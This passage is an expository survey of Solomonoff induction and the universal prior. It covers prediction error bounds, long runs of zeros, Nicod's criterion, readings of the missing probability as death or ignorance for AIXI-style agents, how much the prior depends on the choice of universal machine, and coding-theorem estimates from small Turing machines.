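With the usual weight $w = 2^{-K(\nu)}$, M's total log loss on x exceeds that of $\nu$ by at most about $K(\nu)$ bits, however long x is. Sterkenburg notes that this bound holds on every sequence, so $\nu$ does not have to be the true distribution.

If $\nu$ predicts one particular sequence with certainty, it loses nothing on that sequence, and M's total loss is about $K(\nu)$ bits. If $K(\nu)$ is 100 bits, M can give the correct bit a probability of one half or less at most about 100 times, and a probability of 90 per cent or less at most about 658 times. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007) point out in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* that we cannot expect a better bound for binary data, because each observation reveals at most one bit about the process.

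If the data come from a random process $\mu$, we want M's forecasts to approach the true probabilities. Solomonoff proved that for every computable measure $\mu$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \left( M(0 \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(0 \mid x_{<t}) \right)^2 \;\leq\; \frac{\ln 2}{2}\, K(\mu) + O(1),$$

where $x_{<t}$ is everything observed before step t and $\mathbb{E}_\mu$ is the average over sequences that $\mu$ generates. This follows from the log-loss bound. Measured with natural logarithms, the total expected extra loss is at most $K(\mu) \ln 2$, and the expected extra loss at each step is at least twice the squared error (Pinsker's inequality). Some papers give the constant as $\ln 2$ because they add up the squared errors for both symbols.

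For a 100-bit process, the expected total squared error is at most about 35. M's forecast is therefore off by more than 0.1 at most about 3,500 times, on average.

Good forecasts also lead to good decisions. In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, Hutter (2007) considers someone who uses M to choose an action at each step and loses between 0 and 1 each time. The square root of their total expected loss is at most $\sqrt{2K(\mu)\ln 2}$ larger than the square root of the total expected loss of someone who knows $\mu$. For a 100-bit process, this bound is about 11.8, so if the person who knows $\mu$ has an expected loss of a million, the person using M has an expected loss at most about 2.4 per cent higher.

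These bounds assume that $\mu$ is computable, but M also predicts well when a coin's bias is an incomputable number. Laplace's rule of succession is a computable predictor, so M loses at most a fixed number of bits more than it. M's extra loss compared with predicting from the true bias can grow without limit, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of flips.

### A long run of zeros

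The bounds limit the sum of the errors, but not when the errors occur. For repeated flips of one coin, the error in the estimated bias typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. M has no comparable rate that holds for all computable processes, because some of them behave in one way for a very long time and then change.

The simplest case is a string of n zeros. Hutter shows that the probability of a 1 coming next is

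$$M(1 \mid 0^n) \approx 2^{-K(n)},$$

up to a constant factor. It is at least this large because a program can read the shortest code for n, print n zeros and then print a 1. Such a program is only a fixed number of bits longer than K(n).

The probability of a 1 after n zeros is at most a constant times $2^{-K(n)}$. None of the strings 1, 01, 001 and so on is the beginning of another, so their values under M add up to at most one. A computer can also approximate these values from below, so the coding theorem gives a bound of this form for $M(0^n1)$. Dividing by $M(0^n)$ gives the probability of a 1 after n zeros, and because $M(0^n)$ never falls below a fixed positive number, this changes the bound only by a constant factor.

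For most n, this agrees with Levin's figure of roughly 1/n, but some numbers have much shorter descriptions. A program can specify $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ as "two to the power of twenty", while a typical number of similar size takes at least 20 bits to describe. If the first description takes 10 bits and the second takes 25, M makes a change after exactly $2^{20}$ zeros about 33,000 times as probable as a change after the typical number.

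The exact ratio depends on the machine, but for larger numbers the machine hardly matters. The probability of a 1 is at least a constant times one in a million after $2^{1000}$ zeros, but at most another constant times $10^{-301}$ after a typical number of zeros of that size.

Hutter writes that M "fears doom on day $2^{20}$ more than on a comparable random day". He admits this looks odd but doesn't think it is absurd. People expected software to fail on 1 January 2000, for example, and the number of cells in an early embryo follows the powers of two. *Simplicity bias, algorithmic probability, and the random logistic map* (2024) uses a one-line equation to construct a sequence in which a very long run of zeros changes to ones at an algorithmically simple point. Laplace's rule gives that change far too low a probability.

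An observer often doesn't know when a sequence began. Nobody knows exactly how many times the Sun has risen, for example, and averaging over the possible starting points smooths out the spikes. The spikes matter more when the start is known, and the malign prior argument relies on moments that are easy to describe.

The probabilities of a 1 after each run of zeros have a finite sum, despite the spikes. Each K(n) is the length of a self-delimiting program, so by Kraft's inequality the sum of $2^{-K(n)}$ over all n is at most one. Large spikes are rare because few numbers have short programs. At most 1,024 numbers, for example, can have programs of 10 bits or fewer.

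After n zeros, Laplace's rule gives a 1 the probability 1/(n+2). These probabilities add up to infinity, so the rule gives zero probability to the run lasting forever, however many zeros have appeared. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) shows that under M this probability approaches one as n grows. This happens because $M(0^n)$ falls towards a positive limit, the probability of zeros forever, and the probability that the run continues forever after n zeros is that limit divided by $M(0^n)$.

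The probability that all later bits are zeros approaches one extremely slowly. After n zeros, the probability of a change at some later time is roughly the sum of $2^{-K(k)}$ over all k from n upwards. This tail, which also appeared when we added up the weights of long programs, shrinks more slowly than any computable function that decreases to zero. M can therefore assign a very low probability to a change at the next bit and a much higher one to a change in the distant future.

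### How much error is still to come?

A forecaster who has already seen some data may care only about future errors. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber bound these by using what the data reveal about the process. If x is the data so far and l is its length, the expected squared error from then on is at most

$$\left[ K(\mu \mid x) + K(l) \right] \ln 2 + O(1),$$

where $K(\mu \mid x)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\mu$ on a machine that can also read x.

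One example is a complicated digital image that repeats forever. With 512 × 512 pixels and 24 bits per pixel, the image may contain about 6.3 million bits of information, so the original bound allows millions of errors. But after the image has appeared once, a short program can produce the rest of the sequence by copying it, so the new bound allows only a constant amount of error from then on.

We cannot simply remove the term K(l). Suppose the true process prints l zeros and then ones forever, and the forecaster has just seen the l zeros. A short program can now describe the process, because it can read l from the length of the data and switch there, so $K(\mu \mid x)$ is small. But nothing in the data indicates that the change will come now. M therefore assigns the switch a probability of only about $2^{-K(l)}$ and loses about K(l) bits on the next symbol.

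Chernov and colleagues also prove a bound that replaces K(l) with the complexity of a number measuring how untypical the data are for $\mu$. For typical data, this bound does not grow with l. It requires a stricter definition of conditional complexity, in which a program that identifies $\mu$ from x must still identify it when x gets longer. The program therefore cannot use the point where the data end. For a sequence that repeats a block of n zeros followed by a 1, the bound on the error after the first block falls from about K(n) to about K(K(n)). When K(n) is 1,000 bits, K(K(n)) is at most about 20 bits, plus a constant.

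### When only some of the bits matter

All these bounds depend on the complexity of the entire process, including parts the forecaster may not care about. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of learning to tell black-and-white films from colour ones. The correct rule may be short, but a process that generates realistic films is very complicated, and the standard bound counts the complexity of both.

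Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed that M's errors tend to zero on the bits that a computable pattern determines, even if the other bits are arbitrary. If every bit appears twice, for example, M eventually predicts the second bit of each pair well. Bauwens and Kuznetsov later proved that the sum of these errors can still be infinite. The sum of their squares is finite, but the known bound grows exponentially with the length of the program for the pattern. For classification rules that run within a fixed computable time limit, they obtained a bound that is polynomial in the length of the rule.

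Suppose every second bit of a sequence is 0 and the bits between them are arbitrary. For some choices of the arbitrary bits, M's probability that the next zero fails to appear goes to zero, but so slowly that the sum of these probabilities is infinite. Multiplying M's successive forecasts for the zeros therefore gives probability zero that they continue forever, however many have already appeared. Such sequences are incomputable, and every computable measure gives the set of them probability zero, so the example matters more for worst-case guarantees than for data from a computable process.

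### Black ravens that lower belief

M does not always satisfy Nicod's criterion, the natural-seeming principle that seeing a black raven should raise one's belief that all ravens are black. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this in *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion*.

Seeing a black raven can make a forecaster less confident that all ravens are black. Suppose the forecaster assigns a probability of 1/2 to seeing only objects that are neither black nor ravens, 1/4 to seeing only black ravens, and almost 1/4 to seeing one black raven followed by non-black ravens forever. The first two hypotheses are compatible with all ravens being black, so the forecaster starts out about 75 per cent confident that they are. A black raven rules out the first hypothesis and leaves the other two almost equally likely, so that confidence falls to about 50 per cent.

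For M itself, Leike and Hutter divide the programs that fit the data before step t into five groups. The sizes below are for a computable sequence in which every raven is black, and ignore constant factors.

| Group | Next observation | Ever prints a non-black raven? | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | no | $2^{-K(t)}$ |
| B | wrong | yes | $2^{-K(t)}$ |
| C | right | no | roughly constant |
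| D | right | yes | falls to zero, very slowly |
| E | none, because output stops | no | falls to zero |

Before the observation, the odds that all ravens are black are (A + C + E) to (B + D). Afterwards, they are C to D, so the belief falls whenever D(A + E) is greater than BC.

Normalising M removes group E, which leaves a comparison between AD and BC. A and B stay within a constant factor of each other, while D becomes tiny compared with C. So from some point on, every observation in a computable sequence without non-black ravens raises the belief that all ravens are black. Nicod's criterion can therefore fail only finitely many times on an endless run of black ravens.

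Without normalisation, it fails infinitely often. A program that prints a wrong symbol at step t must in effect contain a description of t, which typically takes more than $\log_2 t$ bits, but a program that stops at step t can be much shorter. For example, it can start from a simple number n, keep printing as long as it can find a short description of the current step, and get stuck in an endless search at the first step that has none. At such steps E is so much larger than B that DE exceeds BC. Programs in group E count in favour of the hypothesis because they never print a non-black raven, so belief in the hypothesis falls when the next black raven eliminates them.

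The criterion can still fail when M is normalised. After a long run of objects that are neither black nor ravens, the belief that all ravens are black is close to one. If a black raven then breaks the pattern, a fixed share of the remaining weight belongs to programs that will print a non-black raven. At some point, a black raven would therefore lower the belief, whether or not M is normalised. When the observations come from a random process, the comparison can depend on the machine and on chance.

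Leike and Hutter conclude that Nicod's criterion is at fault, and they cite an example by the statistician I. J. Good. One possible world contains 100 black ravens and a million other birds. Another contains 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. If a randomly chosen bird is a black raven, the second world becomes about ten times more probable relative to the first, even though it contains a white raven.

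Good's example shows that a sensible Bayesian can violate the criterion. It does not justify the infinitely many violations under unnormalised M, which depend on counting programs that stop as support for the hypothesis. Whether it is reasonable to count them this way depends on what the missing probability means.

### What does the missing probability mean?

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) describes one option, which is to treat M as an ordinary probability measure over finite and infinite strings together. The probability missing after x is then the probability that the string ends there.

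For an agent, the end of the string means no more observations or actions. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, therefore interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. They prove that an agent maximising expected reward behaves as if death led to a permanent state with a reward of zero. If all other rewards are positive, an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death. If the rewards are shifted so that all are negative, the same agent seeks it. In a model without missing probability, adding the same constant to every reward would not change which action is best.

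On this reading, an agent that survives becomes more confident of surviving. Suppose one environment program carries a 10 per cent risk of death at every step, and another is identical but safe. Each step the agent survives multiplies the risky program's weight relative to the safe one by 0.9. After 50 steps, that relative weight is about 1/194 of its starting value. Only death would be evidence for the risky program, and a dead agent cannot update. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death, on the path it follows, tends to zero even when the true risk does not. It may still assign a high risk to actions it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff.

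Sterkenburg doubts that the gap should be read as the end of the world, because that end could itself be part of the encoded data. The same objection applies here. The result about the zero-reward state supports the objection by showing that an ordinary measure can represent death as one more observation. With such a measure, a designer could choose the reward for death explicitly, whereas the semimeasure fixes it at zero. Sterkenburg adds that allowing the data to stop changes the original problem, which was to predict a next bit that always comes.

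In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a chance of death. They suggest treating it as ignorance instead. When a program stops producing output, it makes no prediction about what comes next, so its weight could belong to any continuation. M then represents a set of probability distributions, each assigning the missing probability differently.

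In the four-program toy machine, the next bit was 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 with probability 1/4, and the remaining 1/4 was assigned to neither. If we treat that 1/4 as ignorance, the probability of a 1 can be anything from 1/2 to 3/4. Normalising instead gives 2/3.

To make decisions with such a set, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which here gives the lowest expected utility across the distributions in the set. An agent that gains one unit if the next bit is 1 would value this prospect at 1/2. If rewards are never negative and can be zero, the worst continuation is zero reward forever, so the integral gives the same values as the death interpretation.

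The two interpretations can disagree if the lowest possible reward is above zero. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a 50 per cent chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. Successive rewards have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so always choosing action 1 is worth 1. If the missing probability means death, always choosing action 2 is worth only 2/3. If it means ignorance, the worst continuation still gives a reward of 1 per step, so always choosing action 2 is worth 4/3 and is the better choice.

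The ignorance reading has a technical advantage, because a computer can approximate the resulting optimal value from below under fairly general conditions. But Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst, and leave open whether some form of normalisation is better justified philosophically.

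## How much depends on the choice of universal machine?

Two universal machines can give enormously different prior probabilities to a particular string. But for any two fixed machines, the difference has a limit that holds for all strings. This limit depends on how many bits it takes to translate programs for one machine into programs for the other.

### Translators between machines

Let U and V be universal machines. Since U can run every program of V, some fixed string t makes U behave like V, so that U(tp) = V(p) for every program p. Solomonoff called t the "translation instructions". If t has c bits, any program for V becomes a program for U that is only c bits longer, and therefore

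$$K_U(x) \leq K_V(x) + c.$$

Coin flips produce t with probability $2^{-c}$, and U then prints whatever V would print on the remaining flips. So $M_U(x)$ is at least $2^{-c} M_V(x)$. V also has a translator for U, of c′ bits, and the same argument in the other direction gives

$$2^{-c} \;\leq\; \frac{M_U(x)}{M_V(x)} \;\leq\; 2^{c'} \quad \text{for every } x.$$

According to *Law without law* (2017), bounds like the one in the invariance theorem are the usual reason for picking one universal machine arbitrarily and defining everything in terms of it.

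If both translators are 100 bits long, one machine can give a hypothesis up to $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) times the weight that the other gives it. The odds between two hypotheses can differ by a factor of up to $2^{200}$, because one machine may raise the weight of the first by $2^{100}$ relative to the other machine and lower the weight of the second by the same factor. If each observation doubles the relative weight of the less favoured hypothesis, overcoming a disadvantage of that size takes 200 observations.

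Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025) collect estimates of these constants in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* Kolmogorov expected reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, a small difference compared with the complexity of *War and Peace*. Levin thought many uses required a difference of only tens of bits and proposed a specific machine that might achieve this, but nobody seems to have used it since. The paper compares a translator between machines to an interpreter for one programming language written in another. On early home computers, an interpreter for a language like Pascal could fit into several kilobytes, which suggests constants of 10,000 to 100,000 bits. John Tromp designed a far more compact language, whose universal program takes 425 bits.

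Differences of this size matter when complexity appears in an exponent. Suppose 1,000 coin flips produce a string with a complexity of 900 bits. About $2^{900}$ strings are at least as simple, so a statistician might multiply the string's probability under a fair coin by that number to get a p-value of $2^{900} \times 2^{-1000} = 2^{-100}$. That is overwhelming evidence that the coin isn't fair. On a machine that gives the same string a complexity of 1,000 bits, the p-value is 1, so the flips give no evidence that the coin is unfair.

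### A machine built for one string

The invariance theorem compares machines chosen before the string. If we choose the string first, we can build a universal machine that makes it as simple as we like. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, starts with an ordinary machine and a string s of a million random bits, to which that machine gives a probability of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. He then defines a second machine that prints s if its input is 0 and, if its input begins with 1, runs the ordinary machine on the rest. The second machine is universal, because it can run any ordinary program with a 1 added to the front, but it gives s a probability above one half.

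The new machine imitates the ordinary one after reading a single bit, but the ordinary machine needs a translator of about a million bits to imitate the new one, because that translator has to contain s.

We can tailor a machine to make a bad prediction in the same way. Suppose an ordinary prior assigns ten zeros a probability of 0.1 and, after ten zeros, assigns another zero a probability close to 1. If the first input bit is 0, the tailored machine prints ten zeros followed by ones forever. Otherwise it runs the ordinary machine on the remaining input. The one-bit program 0 has a weight of 0.5, and the other programs that print ten zeros have a combined weight of 0.05. After ten zeros, the tailored prior therefore assigns a probability of about 91 per cent to the next bit being 1.

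If the eleventh bit is a 0, the special program is ruled out. The remaining programs all have half their usual weight, so from then on the tailored prior makes the same predictions as the ordinary one. Its total log loss on an endless run of zeros is one bit higher, which is the length of the translator. It loses 0.86 bits on the first ten zeros, compared with 3.32 for the ordinary prior, and then about 3.5 bits on the eleventh.

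A machine whose prior makes many bad predictions needs a longer translator. Suppose a tailored machine's prior gives the correct bit a probability of one half or less at 1,000 points in a run of zeros. Its total log loss is then at least 1,000 bits, while the ordinary prior's is only about three bits over the whole run. The tailored machine's translator for the ordinary machine must therefore be at least about 997 bits long.

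A universal machine can be designed so that its prior closely matches any computable probability distribution over the strings of n bits. The machine first reads 20 bits. If all 20 are zeros, it runs an ordinary universal machine on the rest of the input. Otherwise, it uses the rest to draw a string from the chosen distribution. The resulting prior differs from that distribution by less than one in a million on every string of n bits. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a stronger result by Leike and Hutter, that universal priors can be arbitrary on strings of any fixed length. Leike and Hutter also designed priors that make AIXI fail.

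### Do the differences disappear with more data?

Defenders of the universal prior often reply that the choice of machine stops mattering as data accumulate. Sven Neth sets out the argument in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*. By the invariance theorem, two universal priors agree about which events have probability zero. If we normalise the priors, a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 then applies. As two forecasters with these priors observe the same data, their largest disagreement over events that depend on the infinite future tends to zero, except on a set of sequences to which both gave probability zero at the start.

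Sterkenburg reports that for any two of these predictors, there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge. This is consistent with the invariance theorem, because two predictors' forecasts for the next bit can keep differing even when the ratio between the probabilities they give to the sequence so far is bounded. Suppose one forecaster gives the correct bit a probability of 0.6 at odd steps and 0.5 at even steps, and another does the reverse. The probabilities they give to the sequence so far never differ by more than a factor of 1.2, but their forecasts for the next bit always differ by 0.1. Sequences on which two universal priors never converge must be incomputable, since every universal prior converges to the truth on a computable sequence.

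For two fixed machines, the two average complexities per bit converge as a string gets longer. If the programs that translate between the machines are each 100 bits long, the averages for a string of a million bits differ by at most 0.0001. But Sterkenburg points out that if we choose the two machines after we are given the string, its complexities on them can differ by any amount.

Convergence can also take arbitrarily long. A machine can be tailored to expect a switch to ones after a billion zeros instead of ten. It needs a one-bit translator to imitate the ordinary machine, and the ordinary machine needs a fairly short one to imitate it, because "a billion" is easy to describe. Yet after a billion identical observations, the two priors still make opposite predictions about the next bit. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same difficulty with the word "grue", which applies to things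 that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every green emerald seen so far is also grue. Neth observes that long-run convergence gives no reason to expect the next emerald to be green.

### Neth's dilemma

The convergence theorem applies to priors that no computer can calculate. Defenders usually answer this problem by pointing to computable approximations. Neth argues that they cannot then also use the theorem to dismiss worries about the choice of machine, because the approximations need not converge with one another.

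Two simple computable forecasters show how this can happen. The first treats every sequence as fair coin flips. The second splits its probability equally between fair coin flips and zeros forever. If the data are all zeros, then after 20 bits the second gives a probability of about 99.9999 per cent that the zeros will never end. The first still gives the next zero a probability of one half and an endless run of zeros a probability of zero, so each further zero increases the disagreement.

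By Putnam's argument, every computable probability measure gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations may exclude different sequences, so one may give positive probability to a sequence that the other rules out. By a theorem of Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, the first must then give positive probability to the two becoming polarised, meaning that the difference between their probabilities for some future events approaches one, the maximum. This can happen whether the approximations are based on different machines or approximate the same prior in different ways, so agreeing on a machine would not solve the problem.

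If we accepted only approximations that exclude the same events, they would all give probability zero to some of the same computable sequences. The universal prior was supposed to avoid such assumptions about the world.

A defender could also say that the uncomputable prior represents the agent's real beliefs, and the approximation is only a tool for calculating them. Neth accepts that this would avoid the dilemma, but doubts that a physical agent can have an uncomputable prior, since such an agent can presumably only represent and act on a computable one.

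If two approximations both give positive weight to the process that generates the data, they converge to its probabilities and therefore to each other. They can disagree forever only if at least one of them leaves that process out. An approximation that includes every program, subject to a generous time limit, leaves out few processes that anyone would think of.

Sterkenburg has a more basic objection to treating the universal prior as an ideal to approximate. Any computable predictor counts as an approximation for some choice of machine and time limit, because we can design the machine so that the predictor is the only program it can run within that limit. So without a reason to prefer some machines, the advice to approximate the universal prior doesn't rule out any computable predictor.

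### Is there a natural machine?

Müller tried to find such a reason in the translators. His tailored machine can easily imitate the ordinary one, but the reverse is very hard. He proposed that unnatural machines are generally hard to imitate. To turn this into a probability for each machine, he let universal machines imitate one another at random. At each step, the current machine reads one random bit, then responds to its remaining input as a different machine would. That different machine becomes the current machine for the next step. If only one of the two bits leads to a universal machine, the process takes that bit.

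If the process settles into a stable pattern, the share of time it spends at each machine measures how natural that machine is. Suppose only the ordinary and tailored machines existed, with a chance of 1/2 of moving from the tailored to the ordinary one and about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ of moving back. The process would then spend all but about $2^{-999{,}999}$ of its time at the ordinary machine. We could average the priors of all machines, weighted by these shares, and the result would not depend on any initial choice.

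Müller proved that no such stable distribution exists for the set of all machines. He constructed an infinite sequence of universal machines in which each turns into the next with a probability that rapidly approaches one. He compares them to a computer virus, because each imitates many slightly modified copies of itself. A process that enters the sequence has a positive chance of never leaving it, and so of never returning to any earlier machine.

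A second argument uses symmetry. If we rename every machine's outputs by the same computable rule, for example by swapping a string of a thousand zeros with a random-looking string of the same length, the renamed machines imitate one another exactly as the originals did. A stable distribution would therefore have to give a machine the same probability as each of its renamed versions. Each machine has infinitely many renamed versions, and infinitely many equal positive numbers cannot add up to one.

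Some restricted sets of machines do have a stable distribution, but renaming the machines' outputs gives another set that is equally good. Müller concludes that any attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will leave at least this ambiguity, because nothing in the mathematics determines which string should describe which object.

We also can't identify the natural machines as those with short translators for one another, as common programming languages have, because renaming the outputs of a whole family of machines leaves its translators unchanged. If U(tp) = V(p) for every program p, the equation still holds after we rename the outputs on both sides, so the same translator t still works. For example, suppose we rename sequences by flipping every bit after the billionth. The shortest program for zeros forever then becomes the shortest program for a billion zeros followed by ones,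 so grue is the simple concept for the renamed family.

Kolmogorov required only that a machine's complexities be optimal up to a constant, whereas Solomonoff required the machine to be universal. Bauwens and colleagues prove that Solomonoff's stricter requirement does not exclude any of the complexity functions that Kolmogorov's allows. On an optimal machine, no shortest program begins with a very long run of zeros, because replacing the zeros with a record of their number would give a shorter program. We can therefore install a universal machine on the inputs that begin with such a run without changing the complexity of any string.

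The requirements of universality and optimality differ when we add up the probabilities of all the programs for an output, as the universal prior does. On a universal prefix machine, the probability of each finite output is a number whose binary digits are algorithmically random. But there is an optimal prefix machine on which every such probability is a power of two.

We could instead choose a machine that keeps the constants in theorems small. Bauwens and colleagues show how to build one by reserving a 10-bit code word for each of a hundred or so chosen functions, so that applying one of them adds at most 10 bits to a string's complexity. Someone still has to choose the functions, and that choice determines what counts as simple on the machine.

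### Averaging over machines

If no machine stands out, we might average over all of them. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, gives each universal machine $U_i$ a positive weight $h_i$ and uses the prior

$$P(x) = \sum_i h_i \, M_{U_i}(x).$$

Young proves that, if we can approximate the weights from below, these averages are exactly the universal priors. Each universal prior is a weighted sum of hypotheses, and an average of weighted sums is another weighted sum, so every average is a universal prior.

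The converse is less obvious. Take any universal prior $\xi$, including a tailored one, and any average c over all the universal priors. Since c is lower-semicomputable, it is one of the hypotheses in $\xi$ and has a positive weight there. We can remove a small part $\delta$ of that weight and write

$$\xi = (1-\delta)\,\xi' + \delta c,$$

where $\xi'$ is what remains after rescaling. It still gives every hypothesis a positive weight, so it is a universal prior too. This expresses $\xi$ as an average over all universal priors, with most of the weight on $\xi'$. Averaging therefore doesn't eliminate any prior, and the arbitrary choice of a machine becomes an arbitrary choice of weights.

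Averaging does help when the data consist of many separate sequences from the same source, because the forecaster can learn which machines predict them well. Suppose the machine that expects ones after ten zeros starts with 99 per cent of the weight and the ordinary machine with 1 per cent. The tailored machine gives each new sequence of more than ten zeros half the probability that the ordinary one does. After ten such sequences, the ordinary machine has about 91 per cent of the weight. Young proves that the total extra loss, compared with the process that generated the data, is at most $-\log_2$ of that process's initial weight. The average extra loss per sequence therefore tends to zero as the number of sequences grows.

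### Building in what the forecaster already knows

In the argument from accessibility, the reference machine U had access to everything the forecaster already knows. Ebtekar and colleagues put this information, such as a snapshot of the internet, on a second input tape, q, and call U and q together an information vantage point. The prior $M^q(x)$ is the probability that the machine's output begins with x when coin flips determine the bits of its program and it can also read q.

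If q contains interpreters for all known programming languages, a program that uses one of them can include its address instead of the whole interpreter. With a thousand languages, each address takes about 10 bits, so the prior loses at most about 10 bits plus a constant more than a prior based on any one of those languages. Without the interpreters, the difference could be tens of thousands of bits.

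The main theorem compares $M^q$ with any rival predictor $\mu_p$, where p is the rival's code. The extra log loss of $M^q$ on data x, also called its regret, satisfies

$$L(M^q, x) - L(\mu_p, x) \;\leq\; \log_2 \frac{M^{p,q}(x)}{M^q(x)} + O(1),$$

where $M^{p,q}$ is the prior of a forecaster who can read both p and q. The right-hand side is the number of bits by which reading the rival's code would improve the forecaster's predictions of x.

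A universal prior with access to p predicts at least as well as $\mu_p$, up to a constant factor, because one fixed program runs the code p. Giving that prior access to q as well makes it worse by at most another constant factor. So $\mu_p(x)$ is at most a constant times $M^{p,q}(x)$. Dividing both sides by $M^q(x)$ and taking logarithms proves the result.

A rival whose code contains the results of 1,000 future coin flips can therefore beat $M^q$ by about 1,000 bits, while a huge program that anyone can download gains very little. The theorem also covers a randomised predictor whose code includes infinitely many random bits. The length and complexity of this code are both infinite, so bounds based on them are useless, but the new bound stays small because the random bits contain almost no information about x.

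Nobody can reliably invent a predictor that does much better. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that if an r-bit program generates p from q and random numbers, the additional information p contains about x averages at most r bits plus a constant. The chance of exceeding this limit by 20 bits is at most about one in a million.

The theorem guarantees only that no accessible rival has a much lower total loss than $M^q$. $M^q$ may still predict poorly, and the constants still depend on U. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that people could agree on one simple machine and design it to make the constants in their proofs small, as Bauwens and colleagues do. They also note that a finite q can be built into the machine. Their prior is then an ordinary universal prior on a machine tailored to the forecaster's knowledge.

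The prior depends on how q is arranged as well as on what it contains. A library of every possible book is useless, because directions to a particular book are as long as its text. If *Hamlet* is near the entrance, the directions to it are short. Two forecasters with the same files in different orders may therefore have different priors, though the difference is small if both can find everything with short commands.

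Someone must also decide which observations count as background information and which as data. If a forecaster treats a long run of zeros as data, the probability it gives to a 1 next tends to zero as the run gets longer. If the same zeros are in the background information q and the forecaster starts afresh, that probability never falls below a fixed positive number, because a short program that prints a 1 has the same weight whatever q contains. Starting afresh protects the forecaster against rivals scored only from now on. But if it starts afresh in every episode, the bound on its total extra loss is multiplied by the number of episodes, so a forecaster who cares about the total does better to treat the whole history as data.

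## Do measured distributions show the same bias?

No computer can calculate M, but we can feed random inputs to a small machine, a model of a physical process or a neural network and count the outputs. Researchers have found that simple outputs tend to be far more frequent than complex ones in all of these systems. None of the systems runs every program, and researchers disagree about how much we can learn about M from the results.

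### Running every small Turing machine

Jean-Paul Delahaye, Hector Zenil and Fernando Soler-Toscano developed the coding theorem method, which estimates the complexity of short strings by running huge numbers of small Turing machines. Each machine has n internal states, uses the symbols 0 and 1, and starts on a blank tape. Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Tighter Bounds for Algorithmic Complexity Estimation*, give the estimate as

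$$\text{CTM}_n(s) = -\log_2 D_n(s),$$

where $D_n(s)$ is the share of halting n-state machines that print the string s. The formula relies on the coding theorem's link between an output's probability and its complexity.

A machine with n states and two symbols has 2n instructions, one for each combination of a state and a symbol. Each instruction tells the machine either to write a 0 or a 1 and halt, or to write a 0 or a 1, move left or right, and enter one of the n states. This gives 4n + 2 possible instructions and $(4n+2)^{2n}$ machines. There are 10,000 machines with two states, about 11 billion with four and about 27 trillion with five. Sakabe and colleagues report that the main published tables come from the five-state machines. There are about 95 quadrillion six-state machines, so researchers can run only a part or a sample of them.

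We can work through the two-state machines by hand. Of the 10,000 machines, 3,044 halt when started on a tape of zeros. We count the part of the tape that a machine has visited as its output.

| Length of output | Possible strings | Machines with such an output | Average per string |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 1,016 | 254 |
| 3 | 8 | 20 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 0.5 |

The string 0 is common because a single instruction is enough to print it. If the first instruction is "write 0 and halt", the other three instructions never run and can be anything, which gives $10^3$ machines. The eight machines that print four symbols use all four of their instructions, so they have no unused instructions to vary. Unused instructions have the same effect as the junk bits that pad out a short program on a universal machine.

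The method gives the string 0 a complexity of about 1.6 bits and the string 1001, which two machines print, about 10.6 bits. But with machines this small, the counts mostly reflect string length. Among two-symbol strings, 264 machines print 00, 254 print 01, 254 print 10 and 244 print 11. No machine prints 000, while four print 011. Larger machines are needed to distinguish patterned strings from irregular ones of the same length.

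Even the five-state tables cover only very short programs. A table of ten instructions, each with 22 possibilities, takes about 45 bits to specify. Translators between universal machines may be much longer, so the invariance theorem may guarantee nothing useful about programs this short. Researchers therefore have to check by experiment whether different kinds of small machine agree.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) report in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that such estimates generally converge across "natural" reference machines. This is evidence that the rankings do not depend on one unusual design, but it does not identify a uniquely correct ranking, because Müller's renaming argument applies here too.

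For larger objects, researchers use the block decomposition method. They cut the object into blocks small enough for the tables and add up the estimates for the distinct blocks. A block that occurs $m$ times adds $\log_2 m$ bits for the repetition, so the estimate for a thousand copies of one block is about ten bits higher than for a single copy.

The original version treats distinct blocks as unrelated. If one block is the mirror image of another, it counts the full estimated complexity of both, although a short program could produce the second from the first. Sakabe and colleagues propose a version that can describe one block in terms of another, and prove that finding the best set of such descriptions is NP-hard, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist. In the original version, the small machines also have less influence on the estimate as objects grow. With a fixed block size,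 there are only finitely many distinct blocks whose complexity can be counted, and the estimate per block approaches ordinary Shannon entropy, which depends only on how often each block occurs.

### Biased maps that are not universal

Many systems turn an input into an output without being able to run arbitrary programs. An RNA molecule's sequence, for example, determines the pattern in which the strand folds. Kamaludin Dingle, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis argued that simple outputs should still dominate when the inputs are random. Agrawal, Bohlin and Louis (2026), in *How symmetry and complexity shape three-dimensional programmable self-assembly*, state their bound as

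$$P(x) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde{K}(x) - b}.$$

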